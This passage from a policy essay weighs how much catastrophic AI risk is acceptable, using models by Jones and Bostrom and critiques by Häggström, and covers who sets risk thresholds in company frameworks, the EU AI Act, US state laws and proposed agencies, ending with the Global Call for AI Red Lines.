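Suppose AI would raise everyone's income tenfold. In the logarithmic case, *g* is 2.30, so the highest acceptable risk is 2.30/8.30, or about 28 percent. With a curvature of 2, *g* is 0.9 and the limit is 13 percent. With a curvature of 3, *g* is 0.495 and the limit is 8 percent. At the higher curvatures, these limits are higher than Jones's, mainly because this example assumes that income rises tenfold at once with AI and never grows without it.

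The length of the future cancels out of this formula because extinction would wipe out the whole future and giving up AI forever would make the whole future poorer. In a choice between AI now and never, someone who cares about a thousand future generations would therefore have the same limit on acceptable risk as someone who cares only about people alive today.

That changes once waiting is possible. Suppose ten years of safety research would remove the risk, and *N* is the number of years at stake. Going ahead now gives (1 − *p*)*N*(*v* + *g*). Waiting gives the same total without the risk, minus ten years of the gain, or *N*(*v* + *g*) − 10*g*. Going ahead now is better only if

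*p* < 10*g* / (*N*(*v* + *g*))

Someone who counts only people alive today might set *N* at 40, roughly the number of years the average person has left. It would be 10,000 for someone who counts future people equally and expects humanity to last 10,000 years at its present size.

| Curvature | Limit if the choice is now or never | Limit if waiting is possible, *N* = 40 | Limit if waiting is possible, *N* = 10,000 |
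|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 28 percent | 7 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 2 | 13 percent | 3 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 3 | 8 percent | 2 percent | 0.008 percent |

The limits in the last two columns differ by a factor of about 900, although the question and the facts are the same for both. If two people both expect humanity to last 10,000 years but only one of them counts the later years, that person's limit would be 250 times lower. The limit also depends on curvature. Someone with a curvature of 2 who counts only 40 years would accept the ten-year delay that most Australians in the SARA survey favored, while someone with logarithmic values would refuse it.

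Facts still matter in this example. Researchers might find that AI would only double incomes, or that waiting ten years would achieve little. They might also reduce the risk below everybody's limit, and then the disagreement would stop mattering in practice. But as long as the risk is between 0.008 and 7 percent, people who accept the same evidence would give opposite answers.

All these limits apply to AI development as a whole, not to each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his own limit for continued AI development at 2 percent and proposed calling such a number a person's "Faust parameter". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warned against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

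### Counting only people alive now

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the most detailed argument for accepting high risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically, which superintelligence might make possible.

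His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it with a chance *p* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If people gained only 20 years beyond the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

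Bostrom then added the option of waiting to his model. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is a little over nine years. If the risk instead halves every year, that nine-year delay shortens to about four years because the research is finished sooner.

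A more elaborate model assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can test a finished system. In this model, the best policy is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Some of these results depend on further value judgments. For example, if launching carries a 50 percent risk that no research can reduce, the best choice in the model is to launch at once when people value every future year equally, but never to launch when each year matters to them 3 percent less than the one before.

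Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, but he did not claim that only existing people count. His earlier writing is a main source of the view that future people count too. He also wrote that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

### Counting future people

Longtermists hold that the interests of future people matter greatly and that there could be vast numbers of them, so they consider extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing today's 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But Häggström explains that Bostrom once estimated that 10,000 trillion people could live on Earth in the future, and counting them raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives.

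This makes longtermists very patient. If the future lasts a billion years instead of 10,000, the highest acceptable risk in the logarithmic example falls to about 1 in 360 million. The benefits of AI would still be available after a ten-year delay, and the loss from waiting would be tiny compared with the loss from a mistake. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003, concluding that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

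Many people reject the premise that future people count, on the grounds that someone who never comes into existence cannot be deprived of anything. Others accept the premise but distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, because a higher guess about how many people will live in the future could then outweigh every other consideration. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but considers it an impractical detour when AI might kill people who are alive today.

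Caring about the future can also make people accept more risk. Jones found that when AI would also halve death rates, giving more weight to the future pushed the acceptable risk above 90 percent. He illustrated this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. If everyone lived twice as long, the population would double, so someone who wants to maximize total human welfare would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives. Here the alternative to adopting AI is never adopting it. If the longer lives would still be available after a delay, longtermists would again have a strong reason to wait.

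People who disagree about how much future generations matter can still agree about some policies. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed a 1 percent risk over the next decade and that spending could in principle remove half of it. Under these assumptions, a society that cared only about people alive now should spend 15.8 percent of its annual income on reducing the risk, and one that also counted a single future generation as large as the present one should spend 29.5 percent. Both societies would therefore support enormous spending, though they would disagree about the amount.

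### Risks imposed without consent

All these calculations assume that a large enough benefit can justify a risk. On a rights-based view, no benefit can justify risking people's lives without their agreement. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but Häggström points out that AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

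Bostrom's arithmetic shows why consent might matter. He notes that the extinction risk in his calculation could instead be the share of humanity that dies. A plan certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would find that acceptable. A defender of the original gamble could answer that it gives everyone the same odds. But equal odds make the gamble fair only if people would accept it, and nobody has asked them.

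Consent is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that almost no large engineering project could go ahead if each person had a veto. Without a veto, some people bear risks they haven't agreed to, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

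A strict believer in rights would find this too weak, because a majority cannot waive other people's right not to be killed. Yet even a strict believer must allow some risk, or nobody could drive past a pedestrian. Häggström would not object to a risk of one in a thousand billion billion billion. The rights-based limit is thus very small but not zero, and it does not rise with the promised benefits.

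Supporters of faster development can reply that delay also harms people. A patient who dies in 2035 of a disease that AI could have cured by then did not consent to the delay. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether causing a death is morally worse than failing to prevent one. If the two are equally bad, the patient has as strong a complaint as someone killed by AI. If causing a death is much worse, developers need consent in a way that those who urge delay do not.

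### Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill everyone, but the benefits of AI might go mostly to a few. In the now-or-never example with a curvature of 2, a person whose income rises tenfold should accept a risk of up to 13 percent. If AI raised that person's income by only 20 percent, the limit would be about 3 percent, and someone who gained nothing should accept no risk. Company owners who expect most of the profits could therefore sincerely favor a risk that nearly everyone else should reject. Jones calls the effects of AI companies' decisions on outsiders "huge externalities" and thinks the outcome will almost certainly be inefficient unless governments intervene.

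Jones points out that present income also matters, since poor people have more to gain from extra income and so might rationally take larger gambles to get it. On his assumptions, again with a curvature of 2 and a tenfold gain, the limit on acceptable risk is about 26 percent for someone who consumes $20,000 a year and 6 percent for someone who consumes $80,000. These figures depend on the poor receiving the tenfold gain, which is not guaranteed.

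Bostrom adds that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch, because they may not survive a long delay. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off would then have a reason to move faster than the average person would want. Opinion surveys show little sign that older people have this preference. Americans over 65 are much more worried about AI than those under 35. Bostrom allows that stated preferences may differ from self-interest, for example because older people care about their grandchildren or expect less from AI. A government that moved faster for the sake of the old would still be going against the apparent wishes of many of them.

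### Whether such models can guide policy

One objection is that these models are too crude for a decision about human survival. Häggström is alarmed that policymakers might take Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* literally. He doubts that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would give answers close to those in its tables. Bostrom himself recommended not fixating on the specific numbers when he introduced the paper online.

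Jones's inputs are weak. Economists estimate the value of preventing a death largely from small risks, such as the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, and nobody knows whether these estimates apply to a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower his limits. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes the difference between individual death and extinction as insufficiently explored. One reason it gives for why the difference matters is that people whose children outlive them can still value the lives those children will go on to lead.

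These are good reasons not to copy a limit out of a model, but a government still can't avoid the weighing, because any limit it adopts will favor some of these positions over others. As with the error-cost formula, one can work backward from a limit to the views that would support it. Suppose a legislature capped the total risk at one in a million when a ten-year delay would remove that risk. In the logarithmic example, that limit makes sense for someone who believes roughly 2.8 million years are at stake. It would also suit someone who believes that no benefit can justify more than a negligible risk. Anyone who counts only the next 40 years would find it too strict, since the same formula gives them a limit of 7 percent.

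The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at the cap for 18 months would have about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That is above the now-or-never limit for a curvature of 2 but below the limit for logarithmic values, so people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the cap was reckless.

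In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled a cap close to this one. In one scenario, a company that concentrated on safety research first would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but its customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan does not convert one result into the other. A regulator choosing between that policy and a stricter one would have to decide for itself how much more of that value to give up for each further percentage-point cut in risk, because the model cannot determine this.

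## Who sets AI risk thresholds now

AI companies already make the choice that a regulator makes in Gan's model. Each time a company releases a powerful AI system, it accepts, on everyone's behalf, whatever chance of catastrophe the system carries. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws about how companies should make this choice. Three questions help to compare the arrangements: who decides how severe a harm must be to count, who decides how likely that harm may be, and whether an elected body approved those decisions. The table's company entries describe the frameworks that researchers graded in 2025.

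| Arrangement | How severe a harm counts | How likely it may be | Approval by an elected body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure | None |
| xAI's safety framework | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No figure | No figure (each company chooses its own criteria) | For the Act but not the Code |
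| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | For the severity |

An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would meet the thresholds set by xAI and the three states, but not OpenAI's. None of the arrangements specifies a probability.

### Company frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will manage catastrophic risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the promise let the companies define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. The leading companies mostly chose capabilities.

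A company names a dangerous ability and sets a threshold for it, then tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as tighter security or filters that block dangerous requests, and in the most serious cases stop development. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach that threshold if it let OpenAI make an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

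A capability threshold does not show how much risk a company accepts, because the risk also depends on the safeguards. Suppose a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a deadly attack if it had no safeguards. Safeguards that stop nine in ten of these attacks would reduce the added risk to 1 in 1,000, while safeguards that stop 999 in 1,000 would reduce it to 1 in 100,000. Two companies could have the same threshold and both call their safeguards sufficient, even though one accepted 100 times as much risk as the other.

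In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the group SaferAI examined whether companies disclose the risk they accept. They graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent meant the framework did not mention the matter, and 100 percent meant it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

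Scores for setting a risk tolerance were especially low. Meta received 22 percent, OpenAI 16 percent and xAI 13 percent, and the other nine companies scored below 10 percent. Most companies at least partly described the harms they wanted to prevent, but none combined a severity with a probability, and none documented how it set its tolerance. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and expressly declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

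The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since SaferAI compared a young industry with much older ones. The researchers also graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and SaferAI had helped write one of them, G42's. They graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. But the finding about probability is more reliable than the scores, because checking whether a document contains a number takes little judgment.

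Companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes some thresholds, such as Meta's, as tripwires that stop a release or further development. Anthropic and OpenAI use theirs more as a series of steps, each with stronger safeguards. An outsider who learns that a model has crossed a threshold therefore can't tell how dangerous the company thinks it is or what the company will do next.

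Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consider weakening its safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little risk. That is reasonable for one company at one moment, but the baseline moves as new models are released. If ten releases in a row each carry 10 percent more risk than the one before, the last carries 2.6 times the original risk, although no single release raised it by much.

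Ziosi and colleagues also consider adding up different risks an unsolved problem. Company frameworks tend to assess biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately, with no stated rule for the total risk. A company could therefore accept a model with five independent risks of 1 in 1,000 each without considering that the combined risk is about 1 in 200.

### The European Union's rules

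The European Parliament and national governments approved the EU's AI Act in 2024. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but sets no numerical limit on either. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, endorsed in 2025. Companies can sign the Code to show they comply with the Act. A company that signs chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them in a framework it gives to the Commission's AI Office, and judges whether each model meets them. If a model does not meet them, the company must add safeguards or keep it off the market.

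The Code does constrain this judgment by requiring companies to leave a safety margin, for example in case their tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often fail to include one. The Code allows companies to express a risk in words, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the impact, so a company can comply without giving a number.

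The Commission can evaluate a model itself and overrule the developer by requiring it to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw the model. If the Commission did this to a developer that had followed its own risk criteria, Commission officials would have to decide how much risk Europeans should bear, without a numerical threshold from the European Parliament to guide them.

### Three state laws

American state legislators have been more precise about severity. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's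 control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have virtually identical definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law covers the same developers as those two, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. All three laws therefore specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely.

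Legislators wrote exact numbers into other parts of the laws. The laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. For likelihood, legislators wrote only "foreseeable and material". One reader could take "material" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, as with "significant" in the benzene case.

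The single figure for severity also covers a very wide range. An incident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone both count as catastrophic, and the definition does not require the second to be less likely than the first. Limits in other industries usually do require more severe incidents to be less likely.

The definition mainly determines what companies have to write about, not what they may release. Illinois requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. From 2028, the developer must also hire an independent auditor each year to report on whether it has complied. The auditor could find that the developer had ignored its threshold, but would have no legal standard for calling the threshold too high.

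California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just large enough to face the strictest rules.

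New York came closest to setting a legal limit on risk. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill didn't define "unreasonable" with a number either, but the state would have had to argue in individual cases about which risks were too high. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

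### Amodei's proposal and its rivals

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the government should have the power to block a model's release if the model presented "unacceptable risks", as reported in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also quotes his proposal that models should meet "high standards of safety", but neither phrase specifies how much risk is too much.

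Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), government could block a model's training as well as its release. A qualified agency would stop models that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

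This is a kind of standard, because it makes permission depend on safeguards. But someone still has to decide which safeguards each capability requires, and Parekh's account mentions no acceptable probability of harm. A defined process would not solve this, because an agency can hold hearings, publish its reasons and treat every company alike while applying a limit that nobody outside the agency chose.

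Amodei believes the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", though never zero. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Without a number for "very small", it is hard to tell how much of this dispute is about facts and how much is about what level of risk is acceptable.

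Other proposals would leave more of the decision to companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. The companies would choose both the limits and the conditions for crossing them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed shared measures but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in how dangerous they are.

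Another proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate leading models before their release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore leave the decision with developers, as it is now.

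### The argument for regulators

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds for AI. A company collects the revenue from a new model, but outsiders would suffer most of the harm if the model helped to cause a pandemic, so the company has a reason to accept more risk than society would want. Regulators have better incentives and more authority to decide for the public. Until regulators set thresholds, companies should set explicit limits of their own, since they already accept some level of risk with every major decision.

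Koessler and colleagues recommend choosing a risk threshold first and using it to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then not have to trust today's risk estimates fully, which matters because there is little data on AI catastrophes and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Analysts would trace how a model could lead to harm and identify the abilities at which the risk would become too high, and companies would rely mainly on tests for those abilities. Outsiders could at least see what level of risk the capability thresholds were meant to prevent.

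One of the three trade-offs in setting the limit is between harms and benefits, which is the subject of Jones's calculations. Revenue, which shipping regulators used to measure benefit, works poorly for AI because a scientific discovery made with an AI model may be worth far more to the public than to the company that sells the model.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide how much weight to give the drawbacks of safeguards. Suppose another year of testing would cut a model's risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 but delay a useful medicine. A regulator could set the limit at 2 in 10,000 to avoid the delay, or set a firm limit of 1 in 10,000 and require the testing regardless of the delay.

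The remaining trade-off is how cautious to be when risk estimates are uncertain. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and experts' best estimate of a model's risk is 1 in 20,000, but they think it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the regulator uses the best estimate, the model passes, but if it uses the highest plausible one, the model fails. As in the error-cost formula, the choice depends on how much worse it is to allow a dangerous model than to block a safe one.

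The argument shows that regulators have a better claim than companies to make these choices, but not that they have a better claim than legislators. Koessler and colleagues use "regulators" broadly, counting both a presidential order and the EU's AI Act as regulators' work. Tucker would ask whether voters could remove the people who made the decision. But the proposal calls for a discussion of how much risk society is willing to accept, so an agency would not necessarily choose alone.

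Ziosi and colleagues treat the matter more as a problem for specialists. They observe that in American aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and they list the lack of AI acceptance criteria tied to actual harms as an open problem. They name companies' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public as the groups to solve it, but not legislators. Omitting legislators makes sense for measuring risk, but they have a strong claim to decide how much risk people should bear.

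### Whether any of these bodies is independent

None of the public bodies now involved is an independent agency in Tucker's sense. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which the European Parliament can dismiss as a whole. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Developers in California report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and those in Illinois will report to the state's emergency management agency. New York's new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints.

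A legislature could decide whether to make the agency in Amodei's proposal independent. Parekh compares the outside evaluators to the Federal Reserve's bank examiners, who work on site, but access to a company does not make an official independent of politicians. If the agency were federal, *Trump v. Slaughter* would probably prevent Congress from protecting its leaders from being fired by the president.

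Voters have less control over company executives than over any of these officials. They cannot dismiss the executives, and no legislature has given them a goal for acceptable risk. A legislature can regulate a private company at any time, but until it does, the company's decision stands.

### Who decides when the law leaves a gap

The companies' frameworks do the most to settle the disputed question of values without open debate. A company that releases a model has accepted some probability of catastrophe, even if it never wrote that probability down. This decision goes against people who would accept only a much smaller risk, and they had no say in it.

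The state laws do not specify what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. In practice, companies decide, because a developer can release a model before the question is settled. The laws still improve on purely voluntary frameworks, because legislators voted in public on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and companies must publish their frameworks, which critics can then read.

The EU's rules also let the company choose first, but officials can replace its choice. If the Commission rejects a company's criteria as too lax, it will settle a question the European Parliament left open. The Commission could present its decision as a technical finding that the company's safeguards were inadequate, which would make the value judgment harder to see.

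Amodei's agency would face the question more often, because it would have to rule on every model that reached a threshold. If it published its risk estimates, outsiders could gradually learn from its decisions how much risk it tolerated. For example, if it approved a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 5,000 and blocked one at 1 in 500, they could infer that its limit lay between the two. If it published only its decisions, they could not tell whether it had blocked the second model because that model was more dangerous or because the agency had become more cautious.

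## What can be delegated while the acceptable level is disputed

Companies will release many more models before the public agrees on an acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk, if it ever does. A legislature that wants to act sooner has to decide how much of the judgment to give to officials. It has at least five options, ranging from an agency that only measures risk to an independent agency that chooses the acceptable level itself.

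### The legislature sets the level and the agency measures

A legislature could write a risk threshold into law and have an agency estimate whether each model exceeds it. Politicians would answer to voters for the threshold, and experts would answer for the estimates. The agency could even be independent, as some national statistics offices are. Its experts' job security would protect the estimates from political pressure, while the next majority could still change the threshold.

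Legislators have reason to avoid setting a number for acceptable risk, because voters could blame them for it after a disaster. Tucker wrote in The Regulatory Review that the Supreme Court also has an incentive to let Congress delegate without clear goals, because government could not proceed otherwise. European legislators approved a 1-in-200 risk of failure for insurers, but accepting the risk of a bankrupt insurer is much easier to defend than accepting the risk of a pandemic.

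The estimates are also weak. Koessler and colleagues think they are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, so they would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them.

Regulators can avoid the problem by limiting something easier to measure. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023, revised 2026) describes a Chinese standard for chatbots that does this. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Anyone can check the result, but it reveals little about the chance of a catastrophe. If a model refused a dangerous question 95 percent of the time, and each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased the question 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of getting an answer.

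Uncertain estimates are an obstacle only when the plausible range includes the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000. If experts' estimates for a model run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the model exceeds the limit whichever expert is right. For closer cases, the law could state in advance whether the agency should use its best estimate or its highest plausible one. Legislators' reluctance to choose a limit is harder to overcome, since nobody can force them to choose one.

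### Experts advise in public and politicians decide

Where public preferences are unsettled, Tucker suggests that experts publish their advice and elected officials decide. An agency would report how dangerous a model appeared to be, and a minister or president would allow or block its release. The agency's mandate would not need to specify an acceptable level of risk, because the agency would never apply one.

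The United Nations has an advisory body of this kind for AI as a whole, a 40-member scientific panel that presented its first findings in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize its evidence. The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on a danger is clear. Politicians who receive such advice still have to decide how much evidence to require before acting.

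Advice also achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. A June 2026 US executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A president who received an alarming report under this order would need some other legal power to stop the release.

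The main drawback is the loss of commitment. Suppose a minister announces that no company may release a powerful model without a year of work on safeguards. One company expects a foreign rival to release a similar model in six months. It predicts that the minister will then face heavy pressure to approve its model, with or without the safeguards, so it does not start the work. When the rival's model appears, the company has nothing safer to offer, and approval may be the minister's best remaining choice. The builders on the flood plain reasoned the same way.

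Tucker could reply that a legislature should not firmly commit to a level the public disputes, because this would bind the people who disagree with it. Also, an independent agency could hold domestic companies to the safeguards, but the foreign rival's model would still be available, so some of the danger would remain.

A legislature could also make hasty decisions harder without making officials independent. It could require a minister who rejects the experts' advice to publish reasons and wait 60 days, so that the legislature has time to intervene. This would give companies some reason to expect the rule to last, but it would not fully replace commitment, since a determined government with a loyal majority could still approve whatever it liked. People who think competition is the main cause of catastrophic risk will see that as a serious drawback of keeping the decision with politicians.

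### An outer limit that people support for different reasons

People who disagree about the right level may still agree that some levels are far too high. A legislature could let an independent agency enforce only that upper limit and leave every decision about levels below it to elected politicians.

This requires what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result, and on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) described how people in legal disputes often reach such agreements. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. For example, two judges might both rule that an employer wrongly fired a worker, although one believes in individual rights and the other in maximizing welfare. In his lectures *Political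 Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein suggested that such agreements also play a large part in democratic discussion.

The same could happen with a risk threshold. In the simplified example of an AI that raises incomes tenfold, even people who counted only the next 40 years had risk limits of 7 percent or less when waiting was possible. Longtermists and strict believers in rights would accept far less risk. All of them would reject a 10 percent risk without having to settle whether future people count or whether a majority can consent for everyone.

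Not quite everyone would accept this limit, however. Bostrom's simplest calculation, which leaves out the option of waiting, favors building superintelligence at far higher risks. A 10 percent cap on the total risk from AI would also be very loose. It would block a reckless project but would not help an agency choose between risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, where most of the dispute lies.

Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also noted that people often accept an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires. Abstract agreement helps people write a constitution, but an agency told to prevent "unacceptable risk" would still have to decide what that meant, so a limit on AI risk needs agreement on a particular rule.

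### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A campaign that began in September 2025 has been testing whether governments can agree on such limits. The open letter *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, organized by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used to do. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reported more than 200 signatories in the first week, including the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a co-founder of OpenAI. The number later passed 300.

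The organizers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. Tucker warned against settling for the lowest common denominator, but he was writing about designing the powers of unelected officials. A minimal agreement is less of a problem when officials enforce only what was agreed.

The campaign did not endorse any specific red line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. It offered examples, such as bans on deploying AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction and on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorization. By its own account, six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and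 children's safety.

Governments have been slower to converge. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The research institute IISD reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named red lines there as one of four priorities. But red lines are not among the four areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. Those areas are AI's promise for development, unequal access to AI, human rights and international cooperation. Of the campaign's six areas, only children's safety appears. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups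 ranked safety first.

Supporters of red lines also do not all have the same ones in mind. Before the Geneva meeting, the advocacy group Global Partners Digital (2026) wrote that there was already broad agreement on where red lines are needed. It listed biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and AI built to manipulate or exploit people, none of which is a limit on the chance of mass death.

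In September the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The American representative warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). However, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The end of that year would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

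This record partly supports the objection that agreement on a limit may vanish once the limit is made precise. Almost everyone opposes AI that "facilitates" the development of biological weapons, but even a model that explains basic microbiology helps slightly, so a ban has to state how much help is too much, and for whom. Likewise, a company could satisfy a requirement for "explicit human authorization" by having a manager sign a blanket approval once a year. Companies might consider this ordinary management, but people who want to stop AI from designing its successors would see it as a loophole.

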